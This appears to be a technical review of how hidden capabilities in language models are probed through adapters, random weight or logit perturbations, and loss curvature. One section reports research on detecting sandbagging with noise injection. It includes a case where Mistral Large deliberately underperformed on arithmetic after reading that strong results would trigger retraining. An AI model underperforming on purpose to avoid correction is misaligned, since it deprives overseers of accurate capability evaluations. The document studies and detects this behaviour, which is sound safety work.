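Late drops are plausible when a task has many parts. If a task consists of 26 separate facts and each example shows one at random, a model needs about 100 examples on average to see them all. The paper uses this kind of problem, known as the coupon collector's problem, to explain why teaching can produce a rising phase.

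The theoretical paper previews results from an empirical companion, apparently *Bits That Count*. Experiments on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, among others, showed the two patterns in arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. The target task then changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a difference between two tasks, because the researchers supplied the missing knowledge themselves.

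They also looked for the point at which methods such as LoRA start to fall behind full fine-tuning. This happened at around 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 in teaching. For a LoRA with 65,536 trained parameters, that would be about 650 to 6,500 bits in elicitation and over 65,000 in teaching. The reason for such a large difference is still an open question.

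The theory behind EDL covers only supervised training, so it does not yet apply to the reinforcement learning that trained TinyLoRA's 13 numbers. EDL measures the amount of information but not where the capability came from. For example, a model can learn to answer B to every four-option question from a few labels of about 2 bits each, and its EDL per example would fall from the start, as in elicitation.

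The paper's explanation of how one example can be enough fits this case quite well. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4" or "A simple addition problem", and a single example shows which kind of answer is wanted. Similarly, one could say that the model could always write B and that the examples only selected this behaviour. But for an investigator interested in dispositions, that selection may itself be what training taught.

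### A constant push

The shift adapter comes from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They started with ordinary LoRA adapters and split the effect of each one into two parts. If $z(x)$ is the list of activations that enters a weight matrix for the input $x$, an adapter that changes the matrix by $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W z(x)$ to its output. With $\mu$ as the average of $z(x)$ over many inputs, this becomes

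$$\Delta W z(x) = \underbrace{\Delta W \mu}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{\Delta W (z(x) - \mu)}_{\text{input-specific}}.$$

Suppose an adapter adds $(3, 1)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(3, -1)$ for three inputs. The shared part is $(3, 0)$, and the input-specific parts are $(0, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$.

If the shared part is enough to solve a task, the update does not vary with the question, so any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model. Gröger and colleagues infer that the model already held the expertise and that adaptation only put it in a state where it could use that expertise. They call this the potentiality principle, after Aristotle's distinction between having a capacity and exercising it. They also use the principle to explain why random weight changes sometimes improve a model.

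They trained LoRAs on 18 language models and 26 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks were tasks with right answers, such as science questions and topic classification. The other nine were behaviours, including answering in French, repeating the last word of the input and applying an arbitrary cipher. On the 17 tasks, the shared part alone kept 85% of the improvement, and 61% remained when it was removed.

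These percentages add up to well over 100, so either part alone can often produce most of the improvement. The figure for removal also depends heavily on the method. Two other ways of removing the shared part kept 84% and 75% of the improvement. When Gröger and colleagues estimated the shared part from every position in the prompt rather than from the last token, the shared part alone kept 70%, and removing it kept 93%. The experiments are much stronger evidence that a constant is usually sufficient than that the adapter relies on it.

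A more direct test is to train only a shift adapter, which adds a constant vector $b_\ell$ to the activations leaving each layer $\ell$, the same for every position and input. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it has about 43,000 trained parameters, compared with 9.2 million for the LoRA. Averaged over the 17 tasks and 18 models, accuracy was 0.620 without an adapter, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.746 with the shift adapter. The two methods also tended to solve the same questions. Of the questions that one of them newly solved, the other solved 82%, compared with 51% expected by chance.

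Full fine-tuning reached only 0.718 under the same protocol, so it is a poor ceiling in this experiment. If its gain were used as the denominator, the shift adapter would have recovered about 129% of the gap.

### Ciphers and lookup tables

Even if a constant vector is enough to produce a capability, the model may not have had that capability already. The vector can affect different inputs differently, because later layers combine it with activations that vary. It could therefore contain information that the model uses for some questions and ignores for others.

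Gröger and colleagues tested this with two arbitrary rules that no model could have known in advance. One is a cipher that replaces the first letter of the input according to a fixed substitution. The other is a lookup table that assigns an unrelated word to each of the 26 letters, and the model must answer with the word for the input's first letter. The shared part of a LoRA still kept 84% of the improvement on the cipher and 64% on the table, an average of 74%.

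A shift adapter trained directly on either rule also learned it. In an experiment on five models, it learned the rules about as well as LoRA. In another comparison, on all 18 models, it gained 0.68 on these rules, while LoRA gained 0.87. Either result alone shows that a constant update can carry taught content.

Training shift adapters on larger tables tested how much content the adapters could hold. The number of entries the model recalled peaked at 216, for a table of 300, and fell to 115 for a table of 500. LoRA still recalled about 95% of the largest table.

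They then separated the act of looking something up from the entries. They averaged shift adapters trained on 24 different tables, which should cancel the individual entries, and froze the average in the model. With only this average, the model behaved as if it were consulting a table and invented an entry in 98% of its answers. They next trained a second set of vectors to hold the entries of one table. Without the average, these vectors had no visible effect on the model's text. With both, the model returned entries from whichever table the second set contained. This supports a mixed account, in which the original model can use a table but training has to supply the entries.

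Storage size cannot rule out taught content here, although it helped to do so for TinyLoRA. A table that assigns each of 26 letters a word from a list of 1,000 takes about 260 bits, more than the 208 bits in TinyLoRA's 13 numbers. A shift adapter with 43,000 numbers at 16 bits each has room for nearly 700,000 bits, far more than the table needs.

### Inputs the adapter has never seen

To address this difficulty, Gröger and colleagues treat a constant as having brought out a capacity of the model if it works on inputs that never appeared in training. A constant that works only on the items it was trained on has memorized them.

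Shift adapters trained on only eight letters of the lookup table got 28% of the answers right for those letters and 0.1% for the other 18. On the cipher, they got 69% right for letters they had seen and none for the rest. By contrast, when the model could already perform the behaviour, a shift adapter trained on eight examples and tested on new inputs achieved 59% of its full gain on traits such as answering in French, and 68% on simple transformations such as copying the input.

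This works well for detecting a memorized list but less well for a short rule that applies to many inputs, as another of their experiments shows. They gave models lists of 1 to 12 made-up words and trained shift adapters on 10,000 lists for each of several rules. One rule used a random table to assign one of three answers to each word count. On new lists of words that had never appeared in training, the adapters got 93% to 100% of the answers right, even though the models could not have learned from their original training which answer went with which count.

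Gröger and colleagues attribute such successes to what the model already represents. Before adapting the model, they trained a linear classifier on its activations to predict the answer under each rule. The classifier succeeded on every rule that a shift adapter could learn, including the random table. Both failed on other rules, such as the number of vowels modulo three. On two models, a larger LoRA reached 52% to 55% on the vowel rule, while the shift adapters stayed near chance, which is 33%.

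But the classifier, like the adapter, was trained on the right answers. Its success on the random table shows that the model represents the number of words, but the classifier learned which answer goes with each number from the training data. Specifying that pairing takes only 12 choices among three answers, or about 19 bits. Calling the whole capability elicited hides the fact that training supplied the pairing.

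The lookup test exposed the taught content because it held out whole letters. The word-count test held out particular words, but with 10,000 training lists the adapter would almost certainly have been trained on every length. An investigator should therefore hold out the part of the input that the answer depends on, which for the word-count test means some of the lengths.

EDL could also help with such tables. Suppose a model learns each entry perfectly the first time it sees it and guesses on entries it hasn't seen. For a table of 26 entries, EDL per example would be about 4% of the starting loss with one training example, rise to about 30% with around 47 examples, and then fall, which is the teaching pattern. For a table of 12 word counts, the peak would come at about 21 examples, so a study whose smallest training set had 100 examples would miss the rise.

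A shift adapter can also fail when the model has the capability. In the five-model experiment, shift adapters did not learn the number of words modulo three, but they learned it when trained on the 10,000 lists of made-up words. The amount of training data may explain the difference, though the inputs also differed.

Gröger and colleagues found another such case in OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published copies from different points in its training. After 9 billion tokens of training, the model could produce 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin writing systems with LoRA, but only 7 or 8 with a shift adapter. They conclude that the capacity had not yet formed. However, each LoRA trained on only 160 questions, which seems too few to teach a writing system from nothing. The model may have already known the scripts and needed a more flexible update to use them. The score measured only the script, not how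 well the model could write in these languages.

### The same update on an earlier copy

The saved copies of OLMo also help check whether an adapter has only taught a rule so compact that any model could learn it. In the HellaSwag benchmark, the model chooses the most sensible of four continuations of a passage. Always giving the most common answer scores about 26%. After 105 billion tokens of training, OLMo did no better than this without adaptation, and neither a shift adapter nor a LoRA raised its score appreciably. After 449 billion tokens, it still scored only 28% without adaptation, but 71% with a shift adapter.

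Ordinary testing would barely have distinguished these two copies. The adapters were the same size and trained on the same task, so the difference must come from what the model learned between the two copies. A habit such as always answering B should be about equally easy to train into both.

The comparison can't show whether the later copy could already choose a continuation or had only become much quicker at learning to do so. If a task divides into separate items, an investigator can check by leaving some out of training, as with the letters of the lookup table, but choosing a sensible continuation doesn't divide as neatly into items.

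## Testing random changes to the weights

Training finds a helpful change by following the right answers. An investigator can also skip training, change all the weights at random many times, and check whether any of the resulting copies does better than the original. Each copy has the weights

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon,$$

where $\theta$ is the list of original weights, $\epsilon$ holds a separate draw from a normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) for every weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The investigator scores every copy on a selection set of questions, keeps the best one or the best few, and scores those again on held-out questions that played no part in the choice.

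Random noise contains no information about the task, so only the choice among copies adds any. Picking the best of 5,000 copies adds at most $\log_2 5000$, or about 12 bits, far less than the 208 bits in TinyLoRA's 13 numbers. An improvement that persists on held-out questions must therefore come almost entirely from what the model already had. But 12 bits are enough to select for an answer format, or for giving the same answer every time.

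In a model with $d$ weights, the noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is 84 for seven billion weights and $\sigma = 0.001$. But it typically moves the model by only about 0.001 along any single direction chosen in advance, so random changes will rarely bring out a capability that needs a sizeable step in one particular direction.

### Noise as a test for suppressed performance

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) adds noise to a model's weights to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether caused by the developer or by the model itself. Noise normally damages a model, so its score should fall as $\sigma$ grows. But if something is holding the score down, the noise may break that mechanism before it destroys the underlying capability, and the score will then rise for a while.

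They raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, since the models became incoherent beyond that, and repeated this sweep with five random seeds. Their measure is the improvement ratio

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score at any noise level. They took the highest ratio from the five sweeps.

Most of the sandbagging models were ordinary Llama, Mistral and Phi-3 models prompted to get answers wrong. The sandbagging prompt raised every model's ratio on every benchmark, from a range of 1.00 to 1.14 under a normal prompt to a range of 1.18 to 10.3.

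The ratio makes some of these results look more impressive than they are. Phi-3-medium had a ratio of 10.3 on school science questions, so its score must have started below 10%. Guessing among four options gets 25% right, so noise that merely stopped the model from avoiding the right answers would have more than doubled its score without revealing any knowledge of science. An evaluator hardly needs noise in such a case, because a model can only score far below chance if it can tell which answers are right.

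The password-locked models provide better evidence because their suppression is in the weights. Noise raised the score of a locked DeepSeek model on GSM8K fivefold (with a standard error of 1.7) and that of a locked Mistral-7B on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, about threefold. When Tice and colleagues repeated the test with the password in the prompt, noise left the scores almost unchanged, with ratios of 1.00 and 1.01. Both conditions used the same weights and questions, so the rise depended on the lock being active.

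A single sweep was often enough to identify a sandbagging model. In 82% of cases, one sweep of a sandbagging model gave a higher ratio than any sweep of the same model without suppression. The rate was 61% for Llama 3 8B and 100% for the locked Mistral. It was lowest, at 58%, on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning. With five sweeps, a simple classifier that used only the ratio separated sandbagging models from ordinary ones with 96% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. With one sweep, its accuracy was 85%.

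They also found that Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, underperformed without being told to. It was given a developer's note saying that good results in arithmetic would lead to retraining that removed its knowledge of the subject. It then solved only about two thirds of 30 GSM8K problems, although the system prompt asked for its best. Two noisy copies solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. When the note penalized poor results instead, the ratio was only 1.075. The result comes from one model on 30 questions, and the behaviour was fragile, since deleting a phrase about monitoring from the system prompt restored full performance without any noise.

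Tice and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best noise level and to measure the improvement, so part of every ratio is due to chance. The results for ordinary models indicate roughly how much, but an outside evaluator has no unsuppressed version of the model to compare with. Tice and colleagues consider the rise in performance distinctive enough without that comparison, on the premise that noise will almost never substantially improve a model that is already showing its true capabilities.

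### Predicting how far a score should fall

An evaluator without a twin could instead use a baseline for how quickly each task normally deteriorates. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, come close to supplying one. They damaged eight instruction-tuned models in seven ways, including Gaussian noise and methods that developers use to shrink models, and tracked 16 tasks. They first corrected each score for guessing:

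$$c = \frac{a(d) - \kappa}{a(0) - \kappa},$$

where $a(d)$ is the accuracy after damage of size $d$ and $\kappa$ is the accuracy of guessing. The corrected score then fell roughly as

$$c \approx e^{-n h(d)}.$$

Each task has its own fragility $n$, but the strength $h$ is the same for all tasks. If some amount of noise halves the corrected score of a task with $n = 1$, a task with $n = 2$ should keep a quarter of its score, and a task that kept 90% would stand out.

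Tasks with short answers failed in nearly the same order under four kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 within a model. Task fragility measured on other model families also helped predict how much accuracy a model would keep after compression. The median error was about 12 points, compared with 20 to 21 for predictions that assumed all tasks decline equally.

This is a usable baseline for short answers and large anomalies. An error of 12 points would hide many of the rises that Tice and colleagues reported, and a suppressed capability may not have the fragility that Wang and Bagci measured in ordinary models. The order also did not hold for long answers, such as written reasoning and code, where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place. Single sweeps were least reliable on GSM8K, which is one of these long-answer tasks.

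The damage often affected an answer's format before its content. When Wang and Bagci asked models to write each answer twice in a fixed template, 83% of the errors at intermediate damage were outputs that broke the template, and most of those still contained the right answer. Noise tests are therefore another case where it makes sense to score only the answer itself.

### The thicket around an ordinary model

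Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, undermined the premise that noise almost never helps an unsuppressed model. They found that around large pretrained models, many random changes improve performance on a given task. They call such a neighbourhood a thicket, and measure it by its solution density:

$$\delta(m) = P\left[s(\theta + \sigma\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\right].$$

Here $s$ is the score on the task and $m$ is now a margin of improvement. A density of 1% at a margin of five points means one random change in a hundred raises the score by at least five points. The density depends on $\sigma$, which was 0.005 in these measurements.

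Gan and Isola measured the density for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and it rose with model size at every margin they report. With 500 random changes per model, the share of copies that matched or beat the original grew from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

These percentages use a margin of zero, so they count every copy that matches or beats the original. If a change made the model get a few more questions right and about as many others wrong, the copy would match or beat the original about half the time. A rise from 0% to around 50% could therefore mean only that larger models tolerate noise better. The growth at larger margins, such as five points, is better evidence that improvements become more common in larger models.

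The density determines how many copies an investigator needs. If each copy independently has a probability $\delta$ of improving by the chosen margin, the probability of finding at least one improvement among $n$ copies is

$$1 - (1 - \delta)^n.$$

With a density of 1%, 300 copies have a 95% chance of including an improvement. With a density of 0.01%, the chance is only 3%, and raising it to 95% takes about 30,000 copies, or six million answers at 200 questions per copy. A failed search with 300 copies is therefore good evidence only against densities of 1% or more.

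### Specialists and a toy model

The improved copies tended to do better on one task and worse on others. To measure this, Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, ordering the sentences of a story and classifying chemical reactions. They calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks and subtracted the average from 1. They call this measure spectral discordance. It is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if a copy's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on another. Larger models had higher spectral discordance.

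But chance alone would also give a discordance near 1. If all 500 copies were equally good, their ranks would depend on which questions happened to suit them, and the rankings for different tasks would be unrelated. An investigator has to retest a copy on new questions from the same task to establish that it is a specialist.

A much smaller experiment suggests why thickets form. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves, such as waves, straight lines and sawtooth patterns, and then changed their weights at random. When a network had been trained on the full mixture, its changed copies continued a straight line in many different ways, and the best copies followed it closely. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so random changes didn't help. Random changes to an untrained network produced nothing useful. The network trained on the mixture had learned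 several ways to continue a curve, and a random change could shift it towards one of them.

If helpful directions are common, some of the gain from training may come from changing the weights in almost any direction. Gan and Isola suggest that this partly explains why training on random rewards sometimes improves a model. An investigator who trains only a few parameters should therefore compare the result with what random changes of similar size produce.

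### RandOpt and what it improves

Gan and Isola turned the search into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make $N$ random copies of the model, usually 5,000, with $\sigma$ of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the best $K$, usually 50.
4. Answer each new question by a majority vote of those $K$ copies.

By combining 50 answers per question in a vote, RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score from 10.0% to 58.4% on Countdown and from 79.8% to 87.1% on GSM8K. With the same training computation, GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that trained TinyLoRA, reached 32.6% and 83.2%, but it gave only one answer per question. RandOpt's single best copy gained much less than the vote, so an investigator looking for a capability near the model's weights cannot attribute the whole gain to a change in the weights.

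Gan and Isola also examined which GSM8K answers had changed. The checker they used for this rejected a correct number if it did not follow a particular tag. RandOpt with 3,000 copies reached 86.7% on the 1,319 test problems. Of those 86.7 points, 19.0 came from problems the original model had solved but formatted wrongly. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had answered wrongly, which Gan and Isola attribute to better reasoning. The vote lost 0.7 points on problems the original model had got right.

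These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker, far below the 79.8% in the main results. The breakdown is therefore a poor guide to the 7.3-point gain reported there, but it shows how easily a formatting problem can be mistaken for a missing capability. On the strict score alone, the model would seem to have gained about 31 points in mathematics, although it could already solve most of the problems behind that gain.

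An "expert" in this research is any copy that scores well on the chosen measure. When Gan and Isola rewarded an image generator for blue pictures, random search found copies that made bluish ones.

### Whether the thickets are suppressed performance

Since noise can break sandbagging, perhaps Gan and Isola's models had been underperforming all along. They reject this explanation for three reasons.

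Gan and Isola's best argument concerns OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose training data and recipe are public, so anyone can check whether its developers trained it to underperform. RandOpt raised the base model's score on MATH-500 from 31.3% to 59.3%. This is good evidence against deliberate suppression, but Gan and Isola acknowledge that an accidental obstacle, such as a badly chosen answer format, could still have held the model back.

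They add that researchers generally expect sandbagging in larger models, yet RandOpt also helped a model with half a billion weights, raising its GSM8K score from 39.9% to 54.1%. (Their text gives the final score as 61.2%, but their table lists that figure under another method.) But a small model can also have an accidental obstacle, so this result adds little to their argument.

Finally, if the models could already answer correctly and only sometimes withheld the answers, a majority vote over repeated answers from the original model should recover the lost performance. In the RandOpt paper's experiments, the vote usually recovered less than RandOpt. This is evidence against withholding, but it depends on how well the vote was tuned, and later results weaken it.

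If suppression is not the cause, a rise under noise has several possible explanations. An evaluator who sees one should check whether the noise repaired the format or changed the model's preferred answer before concluding that the model was sandbagging. The ordinary models of Tice and colleagues fit this warning in a small way, since their largest ratio, 1.14, came from GSM8K. (A later section covers blind comparisons of detection methods that include noise.)

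### The best of a thousand by luck

Selection creates apparent improvements even when no copy is better than the original. Suppose that every copy would answer 60% of all possible questions correctly. On a selection set of 200 questions, the standard error of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} = 0.035,$$

or 3.5 points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The best copy would therefore seem about 11 points better than the original by chance alone.

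This also affects the search with 300 copies and a density of 1%. If about three copies are truly five points better, the luckiest of the other 297 would, under the same assumptions, score about 10 points too high. More often than not, the top copy would be one of those 297, and the search would fail to identify a real improvement.

Real copies agree on many questions, so their scores vary less than independent ones and the true excess should be smaller than predicted. Even so, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found a gap of roughly the predicted size. With OLMo 3 7B Instruct on Countdown, the best copy improved by 11 points on the selection set but by only 2.4 points on held-out questions. In a further test on 200 held-out questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%, so selection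 gave almost no improvement over choosing a copy at random.

The held-out set must also be large. With 200 questions, a score of around 60% has a standard error of 3.5 points, too large to confirm a gain of 2.4 points. Reducing the error to 1.2 points takes about 1,700 questions, or fewer if the investigator compares the two models question by question.

### Random changes that leave the weights alone

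Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains of RandOpt and then tested how much of the model they had to change. On Countdown, changing all the weights of OLMo 3 7B Instruct and taking a vote raised the score from 66.6% to 90.8%. Changing any one component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of that gain.

They then left every weight alone and added a random bias to the logits, the scores that a language model turns into probabilities for the next token:

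$$\ell_i = \ell + \sigma\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\ell$ is the list of logits, with one entry per token in the vocabulary, and $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers of the same length. Each member $i$ of the ensemble uses the same $\epsilon_i$ for every question and every step of the answer, so it has a fixed set of token preferences. As in RandOpt, the members that score best on 200 questions then vote.

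Such a bias mostly changes the output where the model is uncertain, and the unchanged model determines the rest. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, their logits are 0.69 apart, and a bias with $\sigma = 1$ reverses their order about 31% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.001, it does so about once in two million tries.

How the two methods compare on MATH-500 depends on the number of candidates searched and the maximum answer length. The scores below are for OLMo 3 7B Instruct, with 50 voters in each ensemble. The plain vote uses samples from the unchanged model and needs no search.

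| Maximum answer length | Candidates searched | Original model | Plain vote | Random weights | Random logit biases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 tokens | 1,000 | 63.3% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| 2,048 tokens | 5,000 | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | – |
| 1,024 tokens | 5,000 | 51.0% | 67.3% | 70.0% | 72.7% |

With 1,000 candidates each, the logit biases score 6.6 points higher than the random weights. With 5,000 candidates, the random weights reach 80.7%, two questions behind the logit biases on a 300-question test. The last row uses Gan and Isola's code and settings, with 5,000 candidates for both methods. The difference in that row is 2.7 points, about as large as chance could plausibly explain.

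Dufour and colleagues ran this last comparison on 28 combinations of model and task. The logit biases and the random weights were statistically indistinguishable on 22, and each was better on three of the other six. Most of the gain therefore does not require changing the weights.

In the same comparison, the plain vote scored 88.5% on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while the vote of randomly changed copies scored 87.9%. So the 12.3 points that Gan and Isola attributed to better reasoning do not require any copy to reason better. The original model may reach the right answer often enough for a vote to select it, even when its first choice is wrong. The result also greatly weakens their argument from majority voting, at least for this model and task.

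Weaker models still benefit from selection. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 24.9% on Countdown with a plain vote, 33.2% with random weights and 40.4% with random logit biases. Its sampled answers are less reliable, so removing the worst voters before the vote helps.

Selection can also favor copies that give the same answer every time. On a test that asks for one of ten classes of chemical reaction, both kinds of random change raised this model's score from 6.3% to 31.9%, exactly the score for always naming the most common class. Choosing one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits, and a search among 5,000 copies can supply 12. An investigator who saw only the gain might report latent knowledge of chemistry. Comparing the score with this baseline would prevent the mistake.

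### How far the output explanation reaches

Dufour and colleagues also explain why weight changes and logit biases behave alike. For small noise, a change in the weights shifts the logits by approximately

$$\sigma J(x)\epsilon,$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the weights, for the input $x$. To test this, they looked at the places where noise changed the model's preferred next token. At $\sigma = 0.001$, the formula predicted the new token 89.7% of the time. At 0.004 it was right 47.2% of the time, and at 0.006 only 25.3%.

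RandOpt uses noise of 0.001 to 0.003, where the approximation ranges from good to moderate. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, and Tice and colleagues went up to 0.01. At those larger scales, noise may change the model's computation in ways that a simple shift of the logits does not capture. The formula also describes shifts that vary with the input, whereas the random biases are the same for every question.

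Dufour and colleagues concede that useful structure may still exist near the pretrained weights. Their findings show only that the reported gains do not require it. The largest language model they tested has 7 billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola found the highest densities in one with 32 billion. Nobody has yet shown that logit biases work equally well at that size.

Their result changes where the latent capability appears to be. If a fixed bias on the output is enough, the model was already computing what it needed and failed only in choosing among likely tokens. This still fits the definition of a latent capability, but better sampling and voting would often have revealed it without access to the weights.

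### Wide and narrow regions

Gröger and colleagues offer a third account, based on the model's activations. They propose that each behaviour has an actualizing region, a range of internal states in which the model exercises a capacity it already has. A random change to the weights also changes the activations, and the copy becomes an expert if the change happens to move it into the right region. (Gan and Isola mention another possible explanation, low-dimensional curvature, which belongs to the next section.)

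On this account, random search should succeed more often when the region is wide. To measure the width, Gröger and colleagues trained their shift adapter to produce a behaviour, then lengthened, shortened and rotated its constant vectors until the behaviour weakened. The adapter typically kept at least half of the gain at 0.61 to 1.86 times the vectors' original length, and at rotations of up to 50 degrees.

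They then made 300 random copies of each of 18 models, kept the 20 that scored best on a selection set, and tested those on held-out questions. On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, only a fifth of the selected copies still beat the original on the held-out questions. If any improvement counts as success, some of those copies may have scored well by chance on both sets.

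To test the prediction directly, they searched for the nine behaviours on which they had trained adapters, and found at least one expert in eight models. Within those models, wider regions were associated with more experts, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Across all 18 models, the share of searches that found an expert rose from 0% in the narrowest quarter of regions to 17% in the widest. The correlation supports the account, but it is moderate and doesn't show that width is the cause. A behaviour that the model performs more strongly might have a wider region and also be easier to find for some other reason.

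The account is compatible with the results of Dufour and colleagues. Their logit bias is also a push that is the same for every question, but it is applied at the output instead of inside the model. The disagreement is about whether the push has to move the model into a particular internal state. GSM8K cannot settle this because a vote over ordinary samples already does so well there, so a behaviour that never appears in ordinary samples would be a better test.

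The low success rate matters more to someone looking for a hidden capability. Even in the widest quarter of regions, 83% of searches found no expert. Two of the nine behaviours were arbitrary rules that no random change should produce, but the others included simple transformations such as copying the input, which trained shift adapters produced 87% of the time on average. A model can therefore have a capability that 300 random changes miss but a small trained change reliably brings out.

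## Measuring the curvature of the loss

Random noise moves a model's parameters in every direction at once. An investigator who knows the curvature of the loss can work out how far the parameters can move in one particular direction before the model's predictions on ordinary text get noticeably worse. If that distance is large, moving the parameters in that direction could produce a model that behaves the same on ordinary text but differently on some other task.

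### The second-order expansion

Take a model with trained weights $\theta_0$ and a step $\delta$ away from them. Along the straight line between the two points, the loss depends on a single number $t$, as $f(t) = L(\theta_0 + t\delta)$. Taylor's approximation gives $f(1) \approx f(0) + f'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)$. By the chain rule, $f'(0)$ is $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient, and $f''(0)$ is $\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Therefore

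$$L(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx L(\theta_0) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta.$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the last term changes the loss.

An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction $v$ that the matrix only stretches or flips, so that $Hv = \kappa v$. The eigenvalue $\kappa$ is the curvature in that direction. The Hessian has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so any step is a sum of separate steps along them. If $c_i$ is the distance moved along the $i$-th eigenvector, the loss at a minimum rises by

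$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \kappa_i c_i^2.$$

The valley in the first section had two such directions, $a$ across the valley with curvature 100 and $b$ along it with curvature 0.01. Suppose the loss on a hidden task falls by 1 for every unit moved along $b$ and doesn't depend on $a$. A step of 0.5 along $b$ raises the pretraining loss (the loss on the ordinary text the model was first trained on) by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.00125$ and lowers the task loss by 0.5. A step of the same size along $a$ raises the pretraining loss by 12.5 and doesn't change the task loss.

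Flat directions can therefore hide a capability, but flatness doesn't show which of them do. Suppose a million directions are as flat as $b$ and only $b$ helps with the task. A step of 0.5 in any of them, or in any mixture, raises the pretraining loss by the same 0.00125. A step of that size in a random mixture typically moves the model only about 0.0005 along $b$, and half the time the movement is in the wrong direction.

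### Curvature in a model with billions of weights

The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. Fortunately, one can multiply it by a chosen vector without writing it down:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta_0 + hv) - \nabla L(\theta_0)}{h},$$

where $h$ is a small number. Such a Hessian-vector product takes about as much work as two gradients. If $v$ has length 1, then $v^\top Hv$ is the curvature along it.

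Repeating the multiplication finds the steepest direction. In the valley, the vector $(1, 1)$, which has equal parts $a$ and $b$, becomes $(100, 0.01)$ after one multiplication and $(10{,}000, 0.0001)$ after two, so it soon points almost exactly along $a$. Refinements such as the Lanczos method find several steep directions this way. Flat directions are much harder to separate, because trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and very many close to zero.

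Hutchinson's method summarizes the curvature with little computation by averaging $z^\top Hz$ over random vectors $z$. If the entries of $z$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, this average estimates the trace of the Hessian $H$, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. However, *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2023) shows that random directions reveal only this sum on average. If the loss curves upward by 3 in one direction and downward by 1 in another, the average random slice has a curvature of 2 and looks like the bottom of a bowl. Böttcher and Wheeler recommend plotting the loss along the eigenvectors with the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues instead.

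The trace also determines how much random noise raises the loss. At a minimum of the loss, noise of size $\sigma$ raises it by $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\text{tr}(H)$ on average. If a billion directions each have a curvature of only 0.01, noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ raises the loss by 5. A trained step can stay within one flat direction, but noise moves the parameters along all billion, so the small increases add up.

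For more than a few directions, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\right].$$

Here $x$ is a piece of text and $y$ is a next token drawn from the model's own predictions. The formula uses only first derivatives and requires no labels. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly a small change in the parameters changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It equals the Hessian if the predicted probabilities match the data, which is only approximately true of a real model. It has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot show directions in which the loss curves downward.

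Even the Fisher matrix is too large to store. The Kronecker-factored approximation, K-FAC, handles one weight matrix $W$ at a time. If $a$ now stands for the activations entering $W$ and $g$ for the gradient at its output, the gradient for the matrix itself is $ga^\top$. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top].$$

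The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of $G$ multiplies the whole of $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, storing $G$ and $A$ takes about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. The eigenvalues of $G \otimes A$ are the products $\lambda_i \mu_j$ of each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $G$ with each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ of $A$. If $G$ has eigenvalues 5 and 0.1, and $A$ has 20 and 0.1, the four curvatures are 100, 2, 0.5 and 0.01.

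K-FAC achieves this saving by assuming that the activations and the gradients vary independently. It also treats each matrix separately, which ignores interactions between layers, so its estimate can be wrong for a step that makes coordinated changes to two layers.

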